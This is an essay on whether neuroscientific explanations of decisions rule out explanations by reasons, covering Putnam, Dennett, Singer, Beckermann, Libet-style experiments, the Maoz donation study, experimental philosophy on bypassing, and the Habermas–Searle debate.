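The explanation is geometrical. The peg's side is 15/16 of an inch, so it fits through the square hole. The diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, but the round hole is only an inch across. As long as the peg and the board keep their shape, the peg won't fit through the round hole.

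Putnam imagined someone who treats the peg as a lattice of atoms. In principle, this person could calculate every possible path of the lattice and deduce that none leads through the round hole. Putnam doubted that this deduction was an explanation, and thought that if it was, it was a terrible one, because it hides the few facts that matter, rigidity and size, among countless facts that do not. He called the geometrical explanation autonomous, meaning that it holds whatever the peg's material or microscopic structure.

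The peg example doesn't involve thoughts, so it supports only a general claim about explanation. Daniel Dennett gave an example that involves meaning in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A wire connects two black boxes. Box A has two buttons, α and β, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Scientists find, over billions of trials, that pressing α always makes the red light flash and pressing β always makes the green one flash. They then examine the wire and discover that every press sends a different string of ten thousand ons and offs. Inside box B they find a computer, and they can trace how it processes any string until a light comes on. They can now explain every flash, but they still don't know what the α strings have in common.

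Eventually the two programmers who built the boxes explain how they work. Each box holds a large store of facts about the world, in English in box A and in Swedish in box B. Pressing α makes box A pick a sentence that is true according to its store, such as "whales don't fly", and send it in code. Pressing β makes it send a false one. Box B translates the sentence, checks it against its own store, and lights up red for true and green for false. Dennett concluded that nobody can explain the regularity without mentioning truth or something close to it, even if they know everything about the hardware.

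### Whether the difference matters for blame

Singer could accept all of this and still deny that it affects blame. *Das Konzept der Willensfreiheit in neurowissenschaftlicher Betrachtung* ("The Concept of Free Will from a Neuroscientific Perspective"; Hucklenbroich 2007) reports him as saying that a cold-blooded murderer simply has the bad luck to have such a low threshold for killing. Such a murderer may weigh reasons carefully, but he did not choose the brain that gives so little weight to another person's life.

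This doesn't undermine the reply, because the reply is about explanation. Whether the woman stayed because of her friend doesn't depend on whether she deserves credit for staying. To draw a conclusion about blame from an explanation, we need a further premise about what blame requires, and Singer's critics disagree about it.

Beckermann takes his account of responsibility from John Locke. On this view, people are responsible if they can pause to consider what they should do and can then act on the result. A drug addict may see that the drug is ruining his health and take it anyway, so he lacks the ability to act on his conclusion. Beckermann points out that German criminal law similarly excuses people whose serious mental disorder leaves them unable to see that an act is wrong or to act on that insight. He also argues that people can have such abilities in a deterministic world, just as a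 car in a garage can do 200 kilometres an hour even if the laws of nature ensure that it will stay there all day.

Peter Bieri, another German philosopher, held a similar view of freedom. Teaching notes on Bieri from the Schliemann-Gymnasium (2020), a German secondary school, summarize it as the claim that I would want and do something else if I judged differently. This is the contrast in the first step of the reply, but Bieri supports it differently. According to Scheffer's *Praktische Freiheit* ("Practical Freedom"), he relies on the fact that we cannot do without our understanding of ourselves as agents, and he keeps this understanding strictly apart from the scientific description of human beings. Beckermann, by contrast, wants to find the judging among the neural processes.

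Geert Keil, who believes in a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism, would not be satisfied with either. In *Der fähigkeitsbasierte Libertarismus* ("Ability-Based Libertarianism"), he says that "you shouldn't have done that" implies that the person could have decided differently under the same conditions. If they couldn't, the reproach seems pointless. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism have to reinterpret the sentence, as Beckermann does with his car example. On this point Keil is closer to Singer than to Beckermann, since he and Singer both think determinism would undermine blame as people ordinarily understand it.

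Even if Singer and Keil are right about that, the difference between decisions still matters for what Singer proposes to do with offenders. In his Academy talk, he said that a child who misbehaves could not have done otherwise at that moment but will do otherwise after three or four punishments, because these change the program. Punishment can change a dog's behaviour too, but with people we can also explain what was wrong. Nida-Rümelin remarked in his answer that adults normally deal with one another this way, though not with toddlers or Alzheimer's patients. A society that wants to educate offenders rather than blame them has to know which of them can be persuaded by argument.

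### From computation to reasons

A more serious problem is that a difference in computation does not establish a difference in reasons. The adder's output changes when the numbers change, but nobody thinks that the adder has a reason to output eight. Singer's distinction between conscious and unconscious decisions has the same weakness. A program that calculates income tax applies strict rules to a handful of figures, while a spam filter weighs thousands of crude clues against each other. These programs differ in much the same way as Singer's two kinds of decision, but it would be odd to conclude that the tax program deliberates.

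The electrical facts about the chip don't even settle that it is adding five and three. Suppose its users decide to read a low voltage as 1 and a high one as 0. The run that took five and three to eight now takes ten and twelve to 23. On this reading, the chip always gives the sum of the inputs plus one. An input a becomes 15 − a, an output s becomes 31 − s, and

31 − (a + b) = (15 − a) + (15 − b) + 1.

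What the voltages stand for thus depends on the people who use the chip. A brain has no such users. The edge detectors suggest that what its activity stands for may depend instead on what in the world triggers it. But an edge isn't a reason either, though the edge of a step can give a reason to someone who is about to trip over it.

Beckermann concludes from the adder only that nothing now prevents us from assuming that some neural processes are processes of deliberation. He adds that such a process would have to be open to influence from reasons and arguments, and showing this takes evidence about the particular process. In his own case, the evidence might be that he would also have got up for an email with the same news, but would have stayed in bed if the colleague had rung back to say that the vote had moved to Thursday. No such reasons count for or against the adder's output of eight.

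The objection therefore limits the fourth step but not the first three. An explanation of how two decisions differ has to mention what each responds to, but this could be a blood sugar level or a pattern of sounds rather than a consideration. Everyday life provides plenty of evidence that people's decisions often respond to considerations. A language model's computations differ from one request to the next, but that alone doesn't show that its decisions respond to considerations too.

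### Whether a complete lower-level account would explain the pattern

Singer expects that neuroscientists will one day be able to describe human abilities completely. Perhaps a complete account would also explain the patterns that seemed to need a higher-level explanation. With more work, Dennett's scientists might have worked out the code without help. An engineer with plans of both the chip and the old adding machine could prove from physics alone that each will add five and three to get eight.

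Defenders of the reply should grant that every single case has a complete physical explanation. Beckermann grants this for his own utterance of the word "yes". It consisted of movements of his vocal cords, tongue and lips, which, as far as anyone knows, have a complete physiological explanation. Tracing their causes back into the cortex does not reveal an "I" that intervenes from outside. Beckermann cites Singer, who told the philosopher Lutz Wingert in the newspaper *Die Zeit* (Wingert and Singer, *Wer deutet die Welt?*, 2000, "Who Interprets the World?") that science has no room for a mental agent that acts on nerve cells in some inexplicable way. Beckermann agrees, and his reply does not rely on such an agent.

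The engineer's proof, though, has to include the fact that a certain set of voltages and a certain position of the wheels both stand for eight. These two states belong together because of the part they play in adding, not because of their physical make-up. An engineer who includes this fact has used the description of the two machines as adders and shown why it is true of them. Similarly, scientists who crack Dennett's code will have learned that box A sends truths when someone presses α. Both explanations are reductions rather than eliminations, as with light.

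Putnam's stronger claim is harder to defend. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1999 that the deduction from the atoms explains why the peg won't go through the round hole, even if it contains far more detail than most people want. Some people prefer a general explanation and others a detailed one, and Sober saw no objective rule that makes the general one better. This seems right, especially since the peg's rigidity can itself be explained in terms of atoms. The claim that a lower-level account leaves the pattern wholly unexplained is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that nobody can state the pattern without the higher-level vocabulary, so nobody can explain it while insisting that everything said in that vocabulary is false.

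Hucklenbroich thinks Singer wavers between three positions: that neurons determine everything, that there are two perspectives on the same events, and that culture adds a dimension that needs its own kind of science. When Singer compares society to an ant colony, he counts our deliberations among the factors that make us act, but adds that they all have a neural correlate. Hucklenbroich takes him to mean that only the correlate matters. But a deliberation can have a neural correlate and still matter, just as the numbers in a sum matter even though a chip represents them as voltages. Singer also admits that no continuous path yet leads from neuroscience to psychology, and that researchers make do with correlations for now.

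A defender of the redescription thesis can accept most of this, including that people need to talk about the vote and the sick friend to pick out the pattern, and still hold that in every case the neurons alone cause what happens. The adder and the boxes can't refute this, because they show only that certain regularities can't be stated without the higher-level description, not that what it describes has any effects of its own.

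## Mechanisms that carry reasons and mechanisms that bypass them

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, the lower leg kicks. The patient may have an excellent reason to keep still, such as not kicking the doctor, but it makes no difference because the signal runs from the tendon to the spinal cord and straight back to the thigh. Here a mechanistic explanation does rule out an explanation by reasons. If the mechanism that made the woman put down her bag worked like the knee reflex, it would be false that she stayed because of her sick friend.

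*Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* (Murray and Nahmias, 2012) defines a process as bypassing a person's mental states if the person ends up doing the same thing no matter what they thought, wanted or tried to do. A keyword filter can do something similar to a chatbot. If the filter blocks every message containing "password", the chatbot will refuse to explain what makes a good password, however the language model behind the filter would have responded.

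An agent's reasons here are the considerations as the agent saw them. The mechanism that produced an action bypasses those reasons if, with the mechanism at work and everything else held fixed, the action would have happened whatever the reasons had been. The mechanism carries the reasons if some changes in them would have changed the action through the mechanism, in a direction that fits the new reasons. For instance, if the woman had learned that her friend had recovered, she would have gone to the station.

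Weighing reasons requires more than carrying one of them, because the effect of each consideration on a decision depends on the considerations against it. The woman might stay at home with a friend who has pneumonia but not with one who has a cold, and she might leave even the friend with pneumonia if her own mother were dying. A mechanism that produces this sort of pattern across many considerations implements the weighing of reasons, whether it is made of neurons or something else.

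The test is whether the action would have changed if the reasons had been different and the same mechanism had operated. An example in the style of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows why the definition holds the mechanism fixed. Suppose somebody had secretly put an implant in the woman's brain that would have made her stay if she had been about to leave. She stayed for her friend's sake, so the implant never switched on. She would have stayed whatever her reasons, but she still acted on the one she had.

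*The relationship between free will and consciousness* (Asma, 2022) retells an example of Davidson's that raises the opposite problem. A climber intends to let go of a rope to rid himself of another climber's weight, and the intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens by accident. He would have held on without the intention, but letting go was not something he did for a reason. Varying other considerations helps to show this. If he had noticed that letting go would make him fall too, his hand would still have slipped, whereas a climber acting on his reasons would have gripped harder. This test seems to classify the case correctly, though Asma reports that no general solution to such cases has gained acceptance.

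### Reasons-responsiveness and the addict

Fischer and Ravizza based a theory of responsibility on this kind of dependence in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They separate receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Weak responsiveness requires only one other scenario in which the agent would respond to a reason to act differently. This is not enough for responsibility, because someone who would leave a burning house only if a brass band asked him to would meet the requirement. They therefore require the agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. For reactivity, they still require only one scenario, because we hold weak-willed people responsible even though they often see what they should do and fail to do it.

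The capacity to pause and consider, as Locke describes it, lets people respond to more reasons. According to the passages that Beckermann quotes, without this capacity the most pressing uneasiness would determine what we do next. Locke accepted that the result of considering may determine the will. He asked whether anybody would want to be a fool in order to be less determined by wise considerations. In Singer's terms, the pause lets in variables that would otherwise have reached the competition too late.

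Addiction is the hard case for such views. Frankfurt held that an addict lacks free will if the desire that moves him is one he does not want to be moved by. Beckermann objects that the desire not to be moved might be no freer than the first desire, which would call for a third, and so on. He also thinks Frankfurt leaves out the person's judgement about what is right.

If Beckermann is right that the addict's judgement about his health has no influence on his decision, the mechanism bypasses that judgement, but it doesn't bypass all his reasons. It is still true that he takes the drug to stop the craving, and he wouldn't take the pill if he thought it was aspirin. A mechanism can therefore bypass some of a person's reasons and not others. The same applies to Singer's offender, whose tumour cut him off from social rules but not necessarily from anything else he cared about.

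Real addicts are also less rigid than this, and many will wait until a police officer has gone round the corner before taking the drug. Fischer and Ravizza argue that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any, which would make such an addict responsible. This seems to credit the addict with too much control, because somebody who can resist for ten minutes under threat of arrest may be unable to resist for a year to protect his liver.

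According to Rinofner-Kreidl's *Compatibilistic Visions*, the philosopher Michael Pauen counts something as a personal preference only if the person could in principle change it through self-control. An addiction is not a personal preference by this definition, so even an addict who is content to be one does not determine his own action. Pauen also reads "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if her preferences had been different". Rinofner-Kreidl objects, as Keil would, that different preferences would make the circumstances different. This is a serious objection to a theory of freedom, but it does not affect the test for bypassing, because to find out whether an action depends on certain reasons, we have to consider what would happen if those reasons changed.

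### Libet's experiment

Many people believe neuroscientists have shown that the brain bypasses conscious decisions. They usually have in mind Libet's 1983 experiment, in which people moved a finger whenever they liked and timed the urge by a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Libet tracked the brain's preparation for each movement using the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage over the brain's movement areas. It is too faint to detect reliably in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

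The readiness potential began at least 0.3 seconds before the reported urge. To infer from this that the brain decides before the person does, we must also assume that the start of the potential marks a decision and that this decision leads to the movement without interruption. If both assumptions are true, the conscious decision comes too late to cause anything. But according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), Libet thought that people could still consciously veto a movement that had begun unconsciously.

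*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) reviews several later experiments that used better measures. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer let participants choose between their left and right hands, and measured when the side of the brain that controls the chosen hand became more active than the other. This happened about 0.8 seconds before the movement, while participants reported deciding about 0.35 seconds before it. Another group used brain scans to predict a choice between two movements up to seven seconds before participants reported making it, but was right only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A third group used electrodes inside the brain and made predictions more than a second ahead with about 70 per cent accuracy.

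None of these experiments varied participants' reasons, so none tested for bypassing. Libet's participants had no reason to pick one moment over another, but they had agreed to take part, which gave them a reason to move. If Libet had offered them fifty dollars to sit still, few would have moved. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that they had consciously formed the intention to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came later.

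The philosopher Markus Schlosser, whom Asma discusses, doubts that such earlier intentions settle the matter, because unconscious processes may produce them too, and consciousness may merely accompany what is already under way. Marc Slors replied that some intentions could not exist without conscious reflection, such as those of somebody planning a flight, who has to combine the timetable with their appointments and preferences. But even if Schlosser is right, an action can depend on reasons, because what a decision depends on is a separate question from when people become aware of it. Asma, for example, stops her bike at a red light without deliberating, and she stops because the light is red.

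### The readiness potential as noise

It has also become doubtful that the readiness potential marks a decision. Guggisberg and Mottaz report that similar potentials occur when people merely expect something to happen, and even before they decide not to move. Some spontaneous movements occur without a readiness potential. Watching for one's own decisions makes the potential start earlier, so Libet's clock may have distorted what he was measuring. In their own study of fast brain waves, which are more specific to local activity, the motor cortex began to favour one hand 0.19 seconds before the movement. Participants reported their intention 0.26 seconds before the movement, so there was no sign that awareness came after this brain activity.

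Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that the slow build-up is largely a product of averaging. In their model, activity in the movement areas drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. From one instant to the next, the activity x changes like this:

x_(i+1) = x_i + (I − k·x_i)·Δt + c·ξ_i·√Δt

I is a constant push towards moving, since the task requires people to move at some point. The leak k pulls the activity back more strongly the higher it gets. ξ is a new random number at each step, c sets the size of the noise, and Δt is the length of the step.

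A river's level behaves similarly. It varies from day to day but stays close to the previous day's level. If someone averages the levels for the fortnight before every flood of the past century, the average will rise steadily towards the flood. But the floods were not determined two weeks ahead, and the river often rose just as much without flooding. Libet likewise looked only at build-ups that ended in a movement. On Schurger's reading, the decision happens when the activity reaches the threshold, much closer to the time people report.

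Not everyone accepts the model. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) finds that the evidence for the role of random fluctuations is so far only indirect, and that how to interpret the animal studies is unclear. Still, anyone who holds the older reading now has to argue for it, since the same curve can arise without any early decision.

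### Choices that matter and choices that don't

If random fluctuations drive movements that people make for no particular reason, no readiness potential should precede movements that express a considered choice. Maoz and colleagues tested this prediction with charitable donations in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019).

They recruited twenty people from the California Institute of Technology and Pasadena, all of whom cared about social causes, but excluded one for a poor signal and another for being unusually slow. Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to give $1,000 to each of fifty non-profit organisations, some on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control. Then they saw pairs of causes 360 times and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided.

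In half the trials, the key determined which organisation might receive $1,000. In the other half, both might receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The researchers made real donations, using a lottery to pick which choice to honour. In both kinds of trial, half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. Occasional memory questions kept participants reading the names even when their choice made no difference.

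| Type of choice | Average time to respond | Chose the cause they had rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 s | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 s | 49% |

The results in the right-hand column nearly meet the test for bypassing. The key participants pressed depended on their ratings when the choice mattered, but hardly at all when it didn't.

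The brain recordings also differed. Before arbitrary choices, a clear readiness potential appeared at the electrode on top of the head. Before deliberate ones, the voltage there did not differ significantly from zero, and its average slope over the last second was about a seventh as steep. Fourteen of the eighteen participants had a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, and five did before deliberate ones. A different signal, which shows the motor cortex preparing one hand rather than the other, was the same for both kinds of choice, so the difference doesn't seem to lie in the movement itself.

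Deliberate choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, which might have obscured their readiness potential. Maoz and colleagues therefore compared each participant's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones. This cut the average difference in time to 0.23 seconds, and the pattern stayed the same. Neither eye movements nor the filtering of the signal explained it.

An effect's absence is harder to show than its presence, especially with eighteen people. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and by convention a value below about a third counts as evidence of absence. The first analysis gave inconclusive values of 0.47 for hard deliberate choices and 0.97 for easy ones. A second, with a different baseline, gave 0.332, and a test of the slopes gave 0.09 and 0.31. Maoz and colleagues conclude that the readiness potential is absent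 before deliberate choices, or at least much weaker. It is safer to conclude only that it is much weaker, because five participants had a significant slope.

The researchers did not ask participants when they became aware of deciding, partly because clocks distort the readiness potential. The study therefore does not show that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate choices. The researchers expect deliberate choices to have a different kind of neural precursor, and remark that denying this would amount to dualism.

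Their results weaken the case for Singer's claim that deliberation has no special status, because they remove the best-known evidence for extending conclusions about idle finger movements to decisions like the woman's. But the model they fitted to their data supports part of what Singer says. It uses Schurger's equation for both deliberate and arbitrary choices. Two signals, one for each key, build towards a threshold of 0.3, and the first to reach it determines which key is pressed. In deliberate choices, the push I behind each signal reflects how much the participant values that cause, and the noise is small. In arbitrary choices, the two pushes are nearly equal and the noise is more than twice as large.

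How much the noise contributes can be worked out by setting it to zero. A signal that starts from zero then reaches the threshold after

t = −(1/k) · ln(1 − 0.3k/I)

seconds. The fitted values for the preferred cause in easy deliberate choices, I = 0.23 and k = 0.52, give about 2.2 seconds, close to the 2.13 that participants took. The values for easy arbitrary choices, I = 0.24 and k = 0.53, give about 2.0 seconds, but participants took only half as long. In the model, noise accounts for most of that difference.

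The fit does not confirm the noise reading, however. Maoz and colleagues gave the movement areas no threshold in deliberate choices and let an unspecified "Region X" decide instead, so the absence of a readiness potential largely follows from how they set up the model. The model is more useful for illustrating how deliberate and arbitrary choices may both be races between competing signals, as Singer holds, even though what people value drives the race in deliberate choices and chance largely drives it in arbitrary ones.

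### What people think a neural explanation removes

Philosophers have also studied when ordinary people think a scientific explanation takes away freedom and responsibility. In 2007, Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran described imaginary beings to participants. They told some that neural processes and chemical reactions completely caused the beings' decisions, and others that the beings' thoughts, desires and plans did. Both descriptions were deterministic, but participants were more inclined to deny freedom and responsibility after reading the neural one. Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, proposed that people who see determinism as a threat often confuse it with bypassing.

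Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, describe how Murray and Nahmias tested this. Some participants read about a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. Others read about a universe that repeatedly restarts from the same conditions and always turns out the same. All rated their agreement with statements about free will, responsibility and blame, and about bypassing, such as "a person's decisions have no effect on what they end up doing". The more participants agreed that the universe bypassed people's mental states, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed to people in it. The correlation was −0.73, so each score accounted for just over half of the variation in the other.

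Rose and Nichols accept that determinism does not imply bypassing, but they think Murray and Nahmias have the order of people's judgments backwards. People may first conclude that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, and infer from this that decisions there have no effect. A correlation between the two judgments doesn't show which comes first. It would also be odd for people to confuse determinism with bypassing only when they think about human action. Most people told about a deterministic universe still say that volcanic eruptions depend on earlier physical processes, and that a computer's program affects what the computer does.

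To compare the two orders, Rose and Nichols asked sixty people about either the French fries universe or one in which human decisions are exempt from causation. The model in which judgements about freedom come first fitted the answers well (p = 0.34, where a low value counts against the model), and the model in which bypassing comes first fitted badly (p = 0.001). The sample was small, and the method infers causes from correlations. But *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), a post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog, interprets similar answers in much the same way. People deny that anyone in a deterministic universe could resist a craving for ice cream, and the post takes this as a sign of how extreme their view of agency is, rather than as a mistake that better wording would remove.

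Whichever order is right, these participants were wrong about John. Earlier events caused his decision to have French fries, and that decision caused him to order them.

People answer very differently when a story makes clear that the person still thinks and chooses. In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson asked students about Jill, a woman who wears a brain scanner for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to correctly predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it, even when she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. The neuroscientists cannot alter her brain activity. On election day she considers how to vote, and she votes as they predicted.

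Of the 122 students in the analysis, 91 per cent agreed that "Jill voted for Governor of her own free will" and 90 per cent that she was responsible for how she voted. Only 12 per cent agreed that people would have no free will if such a scanner existed, and 19 per cent that people would not be morally responsible. Singer expects neuroscience to unsettle our picture of ourselves, but most of these students still attributed free will and responsibility to Jill after reading that all human mental activity is based entirely on brain activity.

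The scientists' inability to interfere seems to matter a great deal. Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter found in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014) that most people see perfect prediction as a threat to free will only if it also makes them worry that somebody is manipulating the person. Nahmias and Thompson cite a survey by the philosopher Alfred Mele in which 73 per cent said people could have free will even if scientists proved that minds are just brains at work, while 79 per cent said that a drug that makes people comply would take it away. These results suggest that many people already distinguish a brain that does a person's thinking from something that overrides it, although surveys can't establish what determinism implies.

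### Which discoveries would defeat a reasons explanation

Suppose neuroscientists had recorded everything that happened in the woman's brain that Friday evening and could rerun it on a computer with some things changed. They might find that a small seizure in the motor cortex opened her hand, and would have done so whatever she knew or wanted. In that case, her friend was not the reason she put down her bag. The same would be true if the news of the illness had never reached the processes that kept her at home, in which case removing the news from the rerun would not change whether she stayed.

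Or they might find that the news reached those processes but had no influence there, because she was dreading the train journey and would have stayed anyway. This would show that the explanation she gave her friend on the phone was wrong, but only because she acted on a different reason. It would not support the view that she had no reasons.

They could also find that the illness could affect what the woman did only until a certain moment. Guggisberg and Mottaz mention a point of no return, after which people can no longer stop a movement they have begun. If the woman had heard just after letting go of the strap that her friend was better, the bag would still have hit the floor. The mechanism bypasses reasons that arrive after this point, but earlier reasons still influenced the movement.

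Other discoveries would not undermine the explanation. Even if we had a complete account of the neurons involved, or could predict her decision perfectly ten seconds in advance, it could still be true that she would have left if her friend had been well. The explanation would also hold if much of the weighing was unconscious, or if random fluctuations affected only the second at which she lets go of the strap. If her reasons were so evenly balanced that a fluctuation tipped the decision, though, her friend's illness would explain why she seriously considered staying, but not why she stayed rather than left.

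Detailed knowledge of a mechanism can therefore support or undermine an explanation in terms of reasons. We know from the anatomy of the knee reflex that the patient's concern for the doctor's shin plays no part in the kick. An equally good map of the woman's brain might show that the news about her friend entered the process and changed its outcome.

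## Whether reasons and neurons belong to separate vocabularies

The sentence "the news about her friend changed what the neurons did" mixes two vocabularies. "News" and "friend" belong to the vocabulary people use when they ask each other for reasons, and "neurons" belongs to the one physiologists use to explain what a brain does. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that nobody can translate either vocabulary into the other. If he is right, neuroscience can't show that the woman had no reason to stay, because it has no words for reasons. But then it is hard to see how her friend's illness could make her hand let go of a strap.

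### One world and two perspectives

Habermas defended this view in a 2004 lecture in Kyoto and in a longer essay, "The Language Game of Responsible Agency and the Problem of Free Will". A language game, in Ludwig Wittgenstein's sense, is a practice of using words by shared rules. Anderson (2007) published the essay in *Free Will as Part of Nature*, with four commentaries and a reply by Habermas.

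In his summary of the lecture, printed in Habermas Forum's *Lecture in Kyoto on "Freedom and Determinism"*, Habermas combines ontological monism with epistemic dualism. Ontological monism is the claim that there is only one natural world, without a separate realm for souls. Epistemic dualism is the claim that people know this world from two perspectives and need both. An observer watches events and explains them by their causes. A participant talks with other people, makes claims, and gives and asks for reasons. A doctor who reads the woman's brain scan is an observer, while a friend who calls to ask why she cancelled her trip is a participant.

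Habermas thinks evolution explains why we need both perspectives. Humans learn to cope with the world of objects only by learning from one another, and for that they need shared meanings and reasons. Even scientists have to agree, through argument, on what counts as firing before they can report that a neuron fired forty times, so nobody ever has the observer's perspective on its own.

In *Neuroscience, Intentionality and Free Will* (2007), one of the commentaries, the American philosopher John Searle reports why Habermas thinks the participant's vocabulary resists translation. Habermas says that when reasons conflict, people have to judge between them by logical rules, and that we cannot describe the result as an effect of states of the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion. He also says that bodily states cannot contradict each other, and that what makes an action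 intelligible is different in kind from anything a law of nature describes.

A faulty adding machine illustrates his point about logical rules. Suppose it gives 9 as the sum of 5 and 3. Physics explains the 9 as completely as it would have explained an 8, but we need arithmetic to identify the 9 as a mistake. Similarly, a neuroscientist could explain how the woman came to think that her friend would want company, and the explanation would be of the same kind whether she was right or had misread a joke.

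Roth objected to the idea that reasons exist in a public space of shared meanings. He said that when somebody explains their reasons to him, only sound waves reach his inner ear, and that the mental world arises in each brain and nowhere else. He is right that only sound waves reach the ear, but people also learn the rules of chess through their ears and eyes. A player who misremembers how the knight moves has still made a mistake, because the rule doesn't depend on that player's brain alone.

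### Searle's reply

Searle agrees that there is only one world, but he thinks the two vocabularies describe the same system at different levels. In his example, he would like another glass of wine, and he would also like to be sober when he drives home. These desires are inconsistent, and both are conscious processes in his neurons, so brain processes can be inconsistent with each other. In the same way, if someone says "it's raining" and then "it isn't", the sounds contradict each other because of what they mean.

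Searle thinks mental causes are no more mysterious than spark plugs. A mechanic can explain how an engine runs by its plugs and cylinders, a chemist can explain it by the oxidation of hydrocarbons, and the explanations do not compete. Likewise, Searle can raise his arm to make his nerves secrete acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, where they meet his muscles.

Searle also thinks Habermas has an outdated picture of neuroscience. Habermas writes as though its results were laws, but neurobiology textbooks contain hardly any laws. They describe how the brain works, and it isn't settled that the neuron is the right unit for describing it. Searle considers it extremely unlikely that anyone will find a type of atomic event that matches every case of remembering, for example. This supports Habermas as much as it counts against him, because it means that nobody is about to translate the vocabulary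 of physics into that of the mind.

A defender of Habermas also has a good answer to the comparison with engines. An engineer can study both a spark plug and its molecules as an observer, and can see how the molecules make up the plug. But people have to weigh a consideration to see that it is a good reason, and weighing it makes them participants. Searle holds that taking a stance towards something generally doesn't change it, but he allows exceptions for money and language. Paper is money only if people treat it as money. If reasons depend on shared practices as words do, the participant's perspective is part of what makes something a reason. Searle would deny this for conscious thoughts, which he says have intrinsic meaning, but he doesn't explain how neurons come to have meaning.

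Searle and Habermas disagree less than they seem to. Searle's argument requires only that both descriptions can be true of one event, and Habermas's only that nobody can work out one description from the other. Both claims hold for speech. A spoken "It's raining" is a pattern of air pressure, but nobody could learn from acoustics alone that it contradicts "It isn't".

### Whether denying freedom refutes itself

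Habermas accuses scientists who deny free will of a performative contradiction, meaning that the way they reach and defend this claim conflicts with it. They weigh evidence, listen to criticism and try to reach rational decisions, and Habermas argues that they must assume they are free while they do this.

The philosopher Jürgen Mittelstraß made a similar argument when he opened the Berlin Academy's 2004 session, as Mittelstraß and colleagues record. Researchers claim objectivity and truth, he said, so they have to see their work as following its own standards. He asked whether they would instead say that a deterministic nature makes them assert that the will is determined. He called science itself the best refutation of a scientific denial of free will.

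Searle accepts that people have to assume they are free. A determinist in a restaurant can't just wait and see what he orders, because he would have to regard even refusing to choose as a free action. But people can discover that something they assumed is false. A neuroscientist may rely on telling colours apart throughout her research and still conclude that colours are a systematic illusion. She could likewise assume that she has free will and conclude that it is an illusion. Searle considers it an open question whether it is. He also objects to calling the argument a "performative contradiction". J. L. Austin, who coined the term "performative", used it for utterances such as promises and orders, so a real performative contradiction would be "I promise you that I will not keep this promise".

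Nida-Rümelin believes in free will, but he too warned against expecting proof from arguments of this type, which start from convictions we can't or won't give up and work back to what must be true for them to make sense. He said Kant correctly saw that Newton's physics required Euclidean geometry, but that the requirement no longer held once Einstein overturned Newton's physics.

To take an argument seriously, people must assume that evidence can change their minds, but they needn't assume that the change had no sufficient cause. Singer can accept that evidence changes minds, since he thinks arguments take effect as neural activity, so he did not contradict himself by arguing for determinism.

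The elimination thesis faces a more serious problem. Anyone who concludes that people never believe anything for a reason has to admit that they don't believe that conclusion for a reason either. The colour scientist can describe her samples by wavelength instead and keep her results, but it is hard to see how she could describe an experiment without the idea that its results support a conclusion. So nobody could accept the elimination thesis because of the evidence, though it might still be true.

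### "Consistent", "incompatible" and "seeks"

At the Academy, much of the argument was about Singer's choice of words. He had said that the brain seeks consistent states and that incompatible patterns of activity compete in it. Nida-Rümelin objected that logicians have clear definitions of "incompatible" and "inconsistent", but that these definitions apply to statements. He said that if neuroscientists want to explain everything in the terms of natural science, they have to develop a vocabulary that does without talk of aims and meanings, and that until they do, nobody will have shown that their programme is coherent.

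Singer took this as a ban on using two vocabularies at once, and he thought science had to use both. Nida-Rümelin replied that he objected only to applying such language to brain processes, for which nobody had defined it. Later he gave the example of a parent who tells a small child that a plant grows towards the sun because it wants to be in the sun. The explanation is false because plants don't want anything.

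Nida-Rümelin is right that the words need definitions, but Singer had more or less given one for "incompatible". The patterns he described interact so that they can't all become stable at once. This physical sense has little to do with logic, though. Searle's desires about the wine are inconsistent, yet he has both at once. The patterns for turning left and turning right can't both become stable, but they don't contradict each other. So even if a neuroscientist shows that a person's brain has settled into a "consistent" state, the person's beliefs may still contradict each other.

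Roth rejected the contrast between reasons and causes. He said that in all the discussions he had attended, nobody had been able to explain how reasons differ from causes, and everyone had finally admitted that reasons must become causes to lead to behaviour. Like Davidson, he counted reasons as causes, describing them as "complex, socially mediated causes".

Roth's definition of reasons as complex, socially mediated causes includes some things that aren't reasons and leaves out some that are. An advertising jingle that makes shoppers reach for the wrong jar is such a cause, but it isn't their reason. A fire in the cellar gives the people upstairs a reason to leave even if they never find out about it and so it doesn't cause them to do anything. Nida-Rümelin claimed only that science cannot fully reduce the role of reasons to laws of nature, not that reasons have nothing to do with causes.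 He admitted that nobody could prove or disprove his claim.

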